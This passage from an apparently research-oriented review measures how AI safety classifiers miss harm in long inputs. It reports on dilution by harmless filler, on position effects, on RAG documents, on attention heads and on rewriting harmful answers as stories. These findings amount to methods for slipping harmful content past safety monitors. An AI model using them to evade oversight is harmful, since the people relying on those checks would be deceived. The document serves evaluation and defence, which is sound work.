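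The comparison rules out length as the whole explanation, because recall differs by 42 points between the two kinds of text even when both are 32,768 words long. It is weaker evidence of how much of the loss comes from dilution and how much from length, because repetition adds evidence of harm as well as words. A 100-word passage appears more than 300 times in the longest text, and a classifier that misses most of the copies may still detect a few. Repetition already seems to help at 256 words, where recall is 9 points higher than with filler. The 18-point fall may therefore understate the effect of length on a text with only one harmful passage. It could also overstate the effect, since hundreds of copies of one paragraph are unlike anything in a classifier's training data.

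The effects of length and harmful share may also not be additive. Longer text might impair a classifier only slightly when every paragraph is harmful, but much more when one in a hundred is. Testing this would require holding the harmful share at 1% or 10% while lengthening the text, and *LongGuard* has no such condition. Chen and colleagues do sort the texts with filler by harmful share. Recall on responses was 83.5% when the harmful passage made up at least half of the text and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. For prompts, recall was 73.7% and 31.7%. But the texts with the smallest shares are also the longest, so this comparison, like the main test, can't separate the effect of share from that of length.

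Even at face value, an 18-point fall in recall is a serious measurement error, since it would create a false difference of about 7 points in the measured harm rate when 40% of responses are harmful. Chen and colleagues found a larger fall when they ran six classifiers on many-shot jailbreaks, which are prompts that precede a harmful request with a long series of harmful example exchanges. Average recall fell from 93.3% on the shortest prompts to 39.4% on the longest, which ran to 58,000 words. Dilution by harmless text can't be the main problem, because harmful material runs through the whole of each prompt. Part of the fall has a different cause. YuFeng-XGuard, one of the six classifiers, gave unreadable output for 88% of these prompts because it followed the examples in them. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, by Du, Tian and colleagues, argues that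 length by itself also harms the performance of general language models, though it doesn't study harm classification.

Adding harmless text around a single harmful passage makes the document longer and the harmful share smaller, and both changes make the labels less reliable. Separating the effects of length and share matters more when experimental conditions differ in only one of them. For example, an experiment might compare responses with one harmful answer in ten to equally long responses with five in ten. Based on *LongGuard*, a classifier would probably miss more of the first group, even though the lengths match.

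### Varying share and length in general language models

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, come closer to varying share and length separately. They used general-purpose chat models as detectors, much as researchers use prompted judges. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model received a numbered list of sentences, mostly from social media, and had to return the numbers of the harmful ones. The harm was hate speech, offensive language or toxic comments, depending on the dataset. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of the text, and the team ran 128 random trials of each setting.

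As a baseline, the models classified one sentence at a time. Llama 3 caught 89% of the hateful sentences, 89% of the offensive ones and 98% of the toxic ones, but only 48%, 43% and 28% of the sentences it flagged in the respective datasets were harmful. When given whole lists, it caught a smaller share of the harmful sentences in all three datasets.

Recall rose steadily with the harmful share, but macro-F1, which averages a model's F1 on harmful and harmless sentences, peaked when about a quarter of the text was harmful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser summarise this as a peak in performance. At a share of 50%, the models caught more of the harmful sentences than at 25% but also mislabelled more of the harmless ones, which lowered macro-F1.

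In a separate test of dilution, the team fixed the number of harmful sentences and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Both recall and precision fell. This test changes length and harmful share together, as *LongGuard* does. The first set of trials separates the two by including lists of different lengths with the same harmful share. Recall also fell with length in those trials, and the pattern continued to 30,000 tokens for Qwen and Mistral, which accept longer inputs than this version of Llama 3.

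This supports the view that length matters even when the share stays constant. But longer texts also require the model to produce longer lists, a difficulty that a yes-or-no classifier would not face. The sentences average about 30 tokens, so at a 25% share a model has to list about five numbers for a 600-token text and about 50 for a 6,000-token one. Some of the lost recall may come from the difficulty of producing a long, complete list. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also tested only small models, which are much weaker than the best judges available in 2026.

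In the long lists, the models flagged roughly the right number of harmful sentences, though often the wrong ones. When they judged sentences one at a time, the number was far off. Llama 3 flagged 71% of the sentences in the hate speech dataset, but only 38% of the dataset was hateful. For researchers who only need a rate, the long lists therefore gave a more accurate estimate, even though recall was worse. This happened because false alarms and misses offset each other, and that balance could shift in another condition.

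### Position and the surrounding text

The position of the harmful passage also affects the label. In *LongGuard*, classifiers detected harmful passages at the start or end of a text more often than those in between. As texts grew from 256 to 16,384 words, this gap widened from 7 to 31 points for prompts and from almost nothing to 18 points for responses.

In prompts of up to 16,384 words, classifiers did well on harmful passages near either end. At 32,768 words, recall for passages at the very end dropped from 55% to 31%. In responses, the start was the best position at every length, and the end was no better than the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the chat format explains this difference, because a classifier checks both ends of a user's message for the instruction but checks the start of the assistant's reply for signs of compliance. They did not test this interpretation by changing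 the format.

Position affects some classifiers far more than others. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, the gap between harmful text at the ends and in the middle was 44 points for Nemotron Reasoning and 38 points for GuardReasoner, both of which write out their reasoning. Position had little effect on GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard. It also had little effect on WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, but only because they missed nearly all the harmful text at those lengths.

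Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested position by putting all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of a 1,500-token list, with the harmful share fixed at 25%. Llama 3 and Qwen detected the most harmful sentences in the first third and the fewest in the last. Mistral did slightly better in the middle third than in the first on two of the three datasets. The two studies' results differ for the end of a text, perhaps because their tasks and models are so different, but in both, harmful text was mostly easier to detect when it came early. In an experiment that reorders a target model's tasks, a classifier may therefore report less harm when the model answers the harmful request fifth than when it answers it first, even if the answers are identical.

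The topic of the surrounding text had a smaller effect. In *LongGuard*, recall was between 1.7 and 4.5 points higher with related filler than with random filler at every length. The effect was two to three times as large for responses as for prompts, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the only exception. Chen and colleagues propose that related text keeps the classifier primed for risk. Alternatively, related text might make a classifier more likely to flag anything, which would also raise false alarms. The paper reports only unsafe recall for this comparison, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

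Changing the type of surrounding text made much more difference. In a smaller replication, Chen and colleagues took 800 passages, half of them unsafe, and surrounded them with real chatbot conversations, computer code or Chinese Wikipedia text. The averages are for six classifiers.

| Filler | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 2,048 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
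| Computer code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |

Recall fell by 33 to 41 points, so the decline isn't limited to English encyclopedia articles. Each length had only about 50 unsafe passages, so the individual percentages are uncertain by ten points or more. The comparison between fillers is more reliable because the same passages appear in all three. Recall was at least 15 points higher in code than in conversation at every length shown, possibly because a harmful paragraph in English stands out among lines of code. For researchers who study input diversity, this means that conditions of equal length can still have different error rates. If a target model writes code around a harmful answer in one condition and dialogue around it in another, it may appear more harmful in the first.

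Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found that explicit abuse was easier to detect than implied abuse, whether sentences were judged singly or in lists. When Qwen judged offensive sentences one at a time, it caught 87% of the explicit ones and 59% of the implied ones. So if longer or more varied inputs lead a target model to express harm less explicitly, measured harm would fall even without dilution.

### False alarms on long harmless text

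*LongGuard* is much better evidence about missed harm than about false alarms. The team removed every piece of filler that the screening classifiers flagged, and those classifiers came from the same list as the ones under test. This was a sensible way to keep real harm out of the filler, but it also removed the harmless paragraphs most likely to set off a false alarm, such as an encyclopedia's account of a massacre or a poison. Natural long documents contain such paragraphs, and a longer document has more chances to include one. The screening may therefore be much of the reason that average safe recall stayed nearly constant.

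Other work suggests that false alarms on long text are a problem. In *RST-Guarder*, Zhang and Wan (2026) score the segments of a long text with existing classifiers and combine the scores according to how the segments relate to one another. They report that this improves detection and significantly reduces the number of harmless texts flagged.

*AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier built by the software company ServiceNow. The team tested it and several other classifiers on 4,326 simulated logs of AI agents at work. These logs contain prompts, reasoning steps and calls to software tools, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. The next table compares the results with the same classifiers' results on public safety benchmarks, which consist mostly of short texts.

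| | Unsafe recall, public benchmarks | Unsafe recall, agent logs | False-positive rate, public benchmarks | False-positive rate, agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 23% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 21% | 6% | 32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 86% | 86% | 13% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (20B) | 86% | 46% | 14% | 2% |
| AprielGuard | 89% | 77% | 11% | 2% |

Granite Guardian, from IBM, kept its recall on the logs only because it flagged nearly everything. Its false-positive rate rose from 13% to 83%. Llama Guard 4's false-positive rate rose from 6% to 32%, whereas padding with screened Wikipedia text had lowered it. Llama Guard 4 could therefore overstate harm in long outputs from a target model that rarely produces any, although the *LongGuard* results alone suggest that it would understate harm.

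The comparison is rough, because the logs differ from the public benchmarks in length, structure and kinds of harm. Of the 1,773 logs that count as safe, 746 also contain an attack on the agent, such as an instruction hidden in its input, and a classifier might reasonably flag some of those. Even if Granite Guardian flagged all 746, it must also have flagged most of the ordinary logs to reach 83%. Good results with padded text also don't guarantee good results on other long material. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard held up best against Wikipedia filler, but its recall was 40 points lower on the logs than on the public benchmarks.

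### A classifier trained on long text

The classifiers that did badly in *LongGuard* may have seen too little long text in training. ServiceNow trained AprielGuard, which has eight billion parameters, on synthetic examples of up to 32,000 tokens. Kasundra and colleagues tested it on 282 long texts of the kind a business might produce, such as incident reports, long conversations and collections of retrieved documents. They started with harmless versions and inserted harmful or manipulative material into some of them at different depths, for example in the case description or in a comment thread. Of these texts, 164 were 8,000 to 16,000 tokens long, 39 were 16,000 to 24,000, and 79 were 24,000 to 32,000.

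AprielGuard caught 96% of the harmful texts and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. This is far better than most of the classifiers did on *LongGuard*'s longer texts, which suggests that classifiers of this size don't have to fail on long texts. The insertions also fit their surroundings better than a random passage placed in a Wikipedia article does.

It is too early to conclude that AprielGuard's errors don't depend on length. Kasundra and colleagues did not test short versions of the same items or break the results down by length. They also ran no other classifier on the set, so the difficulty of the items is unknown. A recall of 96% on roughly 140 harmful texts means about six misses, too few to show a trend across the three length bands. The company also designed both the training data and the test, which may have made them similar.

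AprielGuard can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In that mode it flagged none of the harmless long texts, but its recall on the harmful ones dropped from 96% to 78%. On the public benchmarks, reasoning lowered recall only from 89% to 87%, so a team that compared the two modes on those benchmarks alone would not have expected the larger drop on long texts.

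## What happens inside a classifier as harmless text is added

The classifiers in *LongGuard* are language models with public weights, so researchers can look inside them to investigate why they miss harm. The main suspected cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of a text.

### Attention and dilution

When the model processes a token, it compares that token with the earlier ones and scores each comparison. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 100%, and the model uses these weights to average the information stored at the earlier tokens. Because the total is fixed, every added token takes some weight away from the others.

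Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens, and each gets 20 times as much attention as a filler token. With 200 filler tokens, the passage receives (50 × 20) ÷ (50 × 20 + 200), or 83% of the attention. With 1,000 filler tokens its share falls to 50%, and with 32,000 it falls to 3%, even though the passage and the 20-to-1 ratio haven't changed.

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a factor of 20 corresponds to a score advantage of about 3. To keep 83% of the attention among 32,000 filler tokens, the factor would have to be 3,200, an advantage of about 8. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows that added tokens eventually overwhelm any fixed advantage, and that holding attention steady requires an advantage that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that attention must spread out as the text grows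 in any transformer (the standard design for language models) with a finite vocabulary, because the scores in such a model have a limited range. The proof concerns sufficiently long texts, and doesn't show that a classifier will fail at 30,000 words.

The toy calculation also leaves out differences between filler tokens. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026), five small language models had to find a statement giving "the secret code of the river" in a longer text and report the code. One of the models was right at least 96% of the time when the statement sat in 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. When the filler was other statements about secret codes, its accuracy was 11% to 21% on texts of 8,000 tokens or more, mostly because some of those statements gave a different code for the river. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the attention left on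 the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the surrounding text lowered the probability of the right answer, while length explained 2% to 8%.

Neutral filler hurt the harm classifiers' performance far more. This may be because Liu's question specifies exactly what to look for, while a harm classifier has to detect anything that fits a dozen broad categories, so the harmful tokens may have a smaller score advantage. Competition from similar text doesn't explain the classifiers' results well, since filler on a related topic slightly raised their recall.

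### From attention to the verdict

A classifier such as Llama Guard produces its verdict at the last token of the formatted input, called the decision token. There it gives every word or word-piece in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how likely that piece is to come next. The logit margin is the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe", so a positive margin means an "unsafe" verdict. If the two words share nearly all the probability, a margin of 2 gives "unsafe" a probability of 88%, and a margin of −2 gives it 12%. The margin then carries the same information as the probability that the first output token is "unsafe", which Inan and colleagues use as Llama Guard's score.

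Chen and colleagues measured attention and margins in six classifiers: Llama Guard 3, Nemotron Guard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. They divided each input into the harmful passage, the harmless filler, and the instruction and formatting, then averaged the decision token's attention to each part across the whole model. Between 256 and 32,768 words, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while attention to the filler rose. The average margin shrank in all six classifiers, and recall fell with it.

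In the toy calculation, attention to the passage fell by a factor of 27. The measured fall is probably smaller because the instruction and formatting take a large part of the attention at every length. If they had a fixed weight of 10,000 in the toy calculation, the passage's share would fall from 9% to 2.3%, a factor of just under 4.

When the team repeated the harmful passage instead of adding filler, attention to it was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, as expected without filler to draw attention away. Most of the margins stayed level or rose slightly, which suggests that length alone didn't push these six classifiers towards "safe". But recall on repeated text fell by 18 points across the larger group of classifiers, which stable margins can't explain. The loss may have come mainly from classifiers outside the six, or from a minority of texts that barely affected the typical margin.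 GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which performed best with filler, wasn't among the six, so nobody knows whether it keeps more attention on the harmful passage.

Attention, margins and recall could all fall as inputs get longer without one causing another. To test this, Chen and colleagues calculated average attention, average margin and recall for each of the six classifiers at each of the eight lengths, giving 48 combinations. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after removing the part that a third, here the logarithm of length, can predict.

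| | Correlation | With length held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These figures fit a causal chain. If attention affected recall only through the margin, and the relationships were linear, the correlation between attention and recall would be the product of the other two correlations, 0.65 × 0.83 = 0.54, which is close to the measured 0.56. But a hidden factor that influenced all three could produce the same pattern, and Chen and colleagues say the result is consistent with a chain but doesn't prove one.

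One such factor could be the classifier itself. A better-trained model might attend more to harmful text and also have larger margins for unrelated reasons, and holding length fixed doesn't remove differences between models. The 48 combinations also come from only six classifiers, so they provide less evidence than 48 independent observations would. Margin and recall are linked almost by definition, because the classifier answers "unsafe" when the margin is positive.

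*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) also gives a general reason for caution about attention. Serrano and Smith altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that a large weight on part of a text was only a noisy sign that the output depended on that part. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites such results to argue that researchers must change a model's internal workings to learn what causes its output.

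### Specialised attention heads

Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, which calculate separate sets of weights in parallel. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that a small number of heads in general-purpose models, called "retrieval heads", pick out information from anywhere in a long input. Fine-tuned versions of a model used the same retrieval heads as the original.

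Chen and colleagues found something similar in harm classifiers. The 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage supplied 28% to 52% of the attention it received, depending on the classifier. To select heads for further tests, the team divided each head's attention per harmful token by its attention per filler token, the ratio set to 20 in the toy calculation. They ranked the heads by this ratio at every length and kept the 5% with the best average rank. Most of these were between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers. Their ratio stayed well above 1 at every length, so even in long texts they gave more attention per harmful token than per filler token, although the passage's total share of attention shrank.

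The team then ran the same texts through the general-purpose base models that the six classifiers were built from. At 32,768 words, the top 5% of heads in the classifiers accounted for 34% to 51% of the attention to the harmful passage, compared with 20% to 31% in the base models. The rankings of heads were similar, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.96. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training strengthens existing heads instead of creating a new route for the information.

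The correlations cover all the heads, though, and the lists of top heads seem to have matched less well. The reported overlap score, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was only 0.13 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.09 for YuFeng-XGuard. If the two lists were equally long, about a fifth of the top heads were the same. Safety training may have changed which heads matter most in those two classifiers.

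### Hiding text and amplifying heads

Chen and colleagues also hid parts of harmful texts that were 8,192 to 32,768 words long. The six classifiers flagged 47.8% of the texts when everything was visible and 70.2% when the team hid everything except the harmful passage and the formatting. They flagged only 24.0% when the team kept an equal amount of random filler visible in place of the passage. The team concludes that recall improved because the harmful passage was preserved, not because the text was shorter.

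This result is the best evidence that the filler itself causes missed harm, because the harmful passage stayed the same and only its surroundings changed. But hiding the filler removes both the dilution and the added length, so the result doesn't show which one causes the misses. The random-filler condition doesn't show this either, because recall was bound to be low with the harmful passage hidden. A better test would keep the passage visible and vary the amount of filler around it.

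The 24.0% is odd because the harmful passage was hidden, so those flags were effectively false alarms. Some of the flags in the other conditions may also have been unrelated to the passage. The 47.8% is higher than the main results suggest it should be. There, the same classifiers average about 40% at 16,384 words and 29% at 32,768, which would put the average over the three lengths at about 40% or less. The team evidently used a different sample or scoring method, so these percentages are best compared only with one another.

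Hiding text can also lower accuracy. In some of the tests behind their claim about length, Du and colleagues hid all the irrelevant tokens, and the models still did worse. Liu reproduced a similar drop on multiple-choice questions, but also ran a comparison with the filler left visible. In the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler while leaving a gap in the position numbering lowered one model's accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler caused no drop when it was visible. The effect was much weaker in a smaller model. If the hidden filler in *LongGuard* left similar gaps, the 70.2% may understate how well the classifiers can judge the passage by itself.

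In another intervention, Chen and colleagues multiplied the decision token's attention to the harmful passage in the selected heads, then rescaled the weights so they again added up to 100%. Multiplying by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. This comparison is biased in favour of the selected heads, because a random head may give the passage so little attention that even multiplying it by 8 adds very little.

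The selected heads therefore seem to contribute to the failure, but amplifying them recovered only 6.4 points, less than a third of the 22 points gained by hiding the filler. The amplification was large. Llama Guard 3's top heads gave the harmful passage about 9% of their attention at the longest length, and multiplying by 8 would raise that to roughly 45%.

Recall was still rising at the largest multiplier, so stronger amplification might recover more. The experiment also changed attention only at the decision token. Information about the passage can reach that token through other tokens, and filler may dilute those earlier steps too. The team did not switch off the selected heads to test whether the classifiers could work without them. The evidence that filler causes missed harm is much stronger than the evidence that this small group of heads is responsible, but Chen and colleagues base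 one of their remedies on the heads.

### Averages and maximums in Gemini's probes

Probes, a simpler type of classifier, demonstrate dilution more clearly. A probe is a small model that classifies a text from a larger model's internal activations, the numbers the larger model computes at each token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on requests placed among whole code repositories, in prompts that could approach a million tokens. The probes were trained without long prompts, except in the last row of the table.

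| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Trained as a plain average, then used with the maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, then used with the maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
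| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The plain average missed only 14% of short attacks, and the attention-weighted average missed 10%. Both failed on long prompts because thousands of harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones. Taking the maximum token score largely prevented these misses, but it could produce many false alarms, since one high-scoring token anywhere in a long prompt can be enough to trigger a flag. A classifier can therefore understate or overstate the harm in long text depending on how it combines token scores.

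Dilution can also be avoided. Training on long prompts nearly eliminated it in the attention probe, and so did a better way of combining tokens. Kramár and colleagues also asked whole language models to classify the same prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks and 9% of the short ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 55% of the long ones and 11% of the short ones. The attacks came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, so the test may have been easier than one with harmful text in the middle. Still, mathematical results about very long texts don't imply that every classifier will fail at the lengths people use today.

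### Closed services

Outsiders can't make these internal measurements on OpenAI's Moderation API, because it doesn't return attention weights or activations or let them hide tokens inside the model or amplify its heads. The six classifiers in *LongGuard* have seven or eight billion parameters, and there is little reason to assume that OpenAI's GPT-4o-based model has the same heads or loses attention at the same rate.

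Researchers can still add harmless text and watch how the API's scores change. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 in a category score is comparable to a fall in logit margin from 2.2 to 0.4. But the score could fall because filler diluted the model's attention, because the service split the text and averaged the results, or because OpenAI trained the model to judge a text as a whole. A steady score would also be ambiguous, because the model might handle long text well or the service might split the text internally, as a forum user recalled.

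## Experiments that change the surroundings or style but not the harm

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer and add them to the user's request, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For example, a request for instructions on picking a lock might reach the model with five encyclopedia passages about locks in front of it. A harm classifier that screens the whole prompt also takes the passages as input, although they don't change what the user is asking for. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such passages change the classifier's label.

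### Harmless documents around a harmful request

The team took 6,795 harmful requests from seven safety benchmarks and used a keyword search to find the five best-matching passages for each in English Wikipedia. A standard template put the passages first and the request last. Eight language models produced 54,179 responses to these longer prompts. Five models served as classifiers: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two sizes of GPT-oss, OpenAI's model with public weights. GPT-oss is a general-purpose model that wasn't built as a classifier, so the team gave it the same instructions as Llama Guard.

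Each classifier judged every request with and without the documents. It also judged every response twice, once after the bare request and once after the full prompt. The response was identical both times, and the classifier was instructed to assess only the response. A researcher who varies the input length and then passes both prompt and response to Llama Guard creates much the same conditions.

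The flip rate is the share of items on which a classifier gives different verdicts in the two conditions. It needs no true labels because it compares the classifier with itself, but it assumes that harmless documents never change the correct label. If that holds, one of the two verdicts in every flip must be wrong. A flip rate of 10% therefore means the classifier's error rate, averaged over the two conditions, is at least 5%.

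A low flip rate is weaker evidence, because a classifier that labels everything safe never flips. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge responses in English and in five machine translations. On responses to requests for financial and similar advice, Cohere's Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.7% of the time. But nearly all its verdicts were the same, and its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. On responses to violent and criminal requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched less often, at 94.7%, but its chance-corrected agreement was 0.80.

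The flip rate also doesn't measure the false effect in an experiment, because flips in opposite directions cancel. If a is the share of items whose verdict goes from right to wrong and b is the share whose verdict goes from wrong to right, the flip rate is a + b, but the error rate rises by only a − b.

On prompts, the five classifiers had an average flip rate of 10.9%, and on average 72% of the flips replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. The false-negative rate rose by 7.3 points. Llama Guard 4 did worst, flipping on 24% of the requests. About 90% of those flips were from right to wrong, so its unsafe recall must have fallen by about 19 points. The lowest flip rate was about 3%.

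On responses, the flip rate averaged 8.4% and ranged from 5% to 15%. The team had no true labels for the responses, so it labelled 150 of the flips by hand, 30 for each classifier. It found that 64% had turned a right verdict wrong, though with so few cases that figure is uncertain by about eight points either way. The share also varied widely by classifier. It was 24 of 30 for Llama Guard 4 but only 10 of 30 for Llama Guard 3, so the documents corrected more of Llama Guard 3's verdicts than they spoiled.

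She and her colleagues interpret the response flips as classifiers missing harm they had previously caught, but 46.5% of the 200 flips the team labelled went from safe to unsafe. Those 200 included 50 flips on responses to harmless requests. If the same split held for every response flip, the share of responses flagged as unsafe would change by less than one percentage point, even though one label in twelve had changed. The overall harm rate might therefore remain usable, but a breakdown by topic or target model might not, because the flips need not cancel within each group. The flip rate did depend on which model wrote the response. Responses from Google's Gemma 7B produced the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 and the most in the smaller GPT-oss.

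Some verdicts change even when the input doesn't. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often seven language-model judges contradicted themselves on identical input. This rate, which they call the noise floor, ranged from 0.3% to 4.8%. The study by She and colleagues used settings that remove most randomness but did not report a noise floor. Llama Guard 4 had the lowest noise floor in *Style Over Substance*, so noise can't explain a flip rate of 24%, though it could explain a good part of a flip rate of 3%.

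The documents tended to push verdicts on prompts towards "safe". The team repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests from benchmarks of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Verdicts flipped on about 14% of them, but only a third of those flips changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, and the false-positive rate fell. In *LongGuard*, Wikipedia filler had the same effect on the Llama Guards. The team suggests, without having tested either idea, that classifiers may associate informational prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a more complicated prompt leaves them uncertain.

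### One document or many

The number of documents had little effect on the flip rate. On prompts, going from one document to ten made almost no difference for Llama Guard 3 and the two GPT-oss models, while Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive. On responses, the smaller GPT-oss model's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one document to 15.5% with eight, while the other classifiers' rates rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. She et al. conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause of the flips. That seems to contradict *LongGuard*, in which Chen et al. found that average recall kept falling as the text grew.

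Much of the contradiction comes from the choice of measure. With one document, 55.1% of Llama Guard 4's flips on prompts were from right to wrong, so the flips nearly cancelled out. With ten documents, 94.7% were from right to wrong. Even at a constant flip rate of 24%, that change would have increased the loss of recall from about 2 points to about 21, and the increase was probably larger because the flip rate rose somewhat. For Llama Guard 3, the share of flips from right to wrong rose from 50.4% to 75.1%. One document was therefore enough to make these classifiers unstable, but adding more documents made the classifiers miss more harm, which a nearly flat flip rate doesn't show.

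The two experiments also use different baselines. She and colleagues always compare with the bare request, so their flip rate includes the effect of adding any text at all. The shortest texts in *LongGuard* were 256 words long and usually mostly filler, so that experiment did not measure this effect.

Adding the first document also added the template, which tells the model to answer a question from its own knowledge and the documents, and labels each part. Some of the flips at one document may be reactions to the template. Because the template is already present with one document, adding more documents would probably cause few further flips of this kind. She et al. report no test of the template without documents, so the effects of the template and the documents can't be separated. *LongGuard* joined the harmful passage directly to the filler, without labels.

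Other evidence suggests that a little irrelevant text does not always do much damage. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 safety judges a short explanation of slang or recent events with each prompt. When the team swapped in explanations written for other prompts, the judges' F1 scores barely changed. Individual verdicts did change, but some of these changes may have cancelled out in the F1 scores. Most of the judges were general-purpose models, and the explanations were much shorter than an encyclopedia passage.

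Length is harder to compare. A document in the RAG experiment had at least 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, but many were probably several times longer, because eight of them usually exceeded Llama Guard 2's limit of about 8,000 tokens. Ten documents would then total several thousand words, well short of the 32,768 in *LongGuard*. The harmful request in the RAG experiment also always came last. Classifiers in *LongGuard* detected harmful prompts relatively well near the end of texts of that length, but the recall figures that fell so steeply are averages over five positions.

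The response test put the documents in the user's turn and kept the harmful response in one piece, whereas *LongGuard* put filler around the harmful response itself. The response test's 8.4% flip rate therefore measures how often a longer prompt changes the verdict on the same response, not how well a classifier finds one harmful paragraph in a long response.

After these allowances, the two experiments' results for Llama Guard 4 and the GPT-oss models are compatible. Llama Guard 4 lost a lot of recall in both experiments as harmless text accumulated. The number of documents hardly affected how often the GPT-oss models changed their labels for prompts, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which OpenAI built from the smaller GPT-oss model, kept nearly all its recall up to 4,096 words in *LongGuard*.

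Llama Guard 3 is the exception, because its results differ between the two experiments. In *LongGuard*, its recall fell by 28 points between 256 and 1,024 words. In the RAG experiment, it was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards on prompts, and the published averages imply a flip rate of no more than about 12% with five documents. Recall can't fall by more than the flip rate, so its recall fell less there than in *LongGuard*. Perhaps requests from jailbreak benchmarks are more obviously harmful than many of the passages in *LongGuard*, or perhaps the template's "Question:" label helps the classifier find them. Running the same requests through both designs and reporting recall at each length would show which explanation is right.

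The topic of the documents had a modest effect. When She and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia, the flip rate on responses fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every classifier except the larger GPT-oss. On prompts, random passages caused fewer flips in Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models, but more in Llama Guard 2 and 4. In *LongGuard*, related filler slightly raised recall for every classifier except GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. The results of the two experiments are thus consistent for Llama Guard 4 and the GPT-oss family, and again differ only for Llama Guard 3. Retrieving passages by meaning instead of keywords lowered most flip rates but did not change the overall pattern.

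### Two remedies that barely helped

She and her colleagues raised GPT-oss's reasoning effort from low to high. The larger model then flipped its labels about 0.5 percentage points less often on prompts and 1.5 points less often on responses. Fewer of its prompt flips were for the worse, but it still missed more harm with documents than without. The smaller model used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so the team left it out.

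The team also rewrote the classifiers' instructions to warn them that the prompt might contain retrieved documents and tell them to ignore these. This lowered the flip rate on responses for all five classifiers and on prompts for three. However, in four of the five, a larger share of prompt flips were for the worse. Anyone who tracked only the flip rate would have seen an improvement, even where the classifier had become more likely to err towards missing harm.

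Both remedies left the documents in the text that the classifier read. A researcher scoring responses can often leave the documents out and supply only the original request, as the team did in its baseline. This won't work if the classifier needs the documents to interpret the response, for example when the user asks the model to summarise them.

### The same response in a different style

A target model can also express the same harmful content in a different form. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of attacks on language models, and had another language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. They told it to keep the meaning and keywords. Three human annotators had judged half of the original responses harmful by majority vote.

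Human labels for the rewritten responses matched the original labels on all 100 lists, 99 of the news reports and all 100 stories. Four classifiers were less consistent.

| | Missed harm: original | List | News | Story | False alarms: original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
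| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

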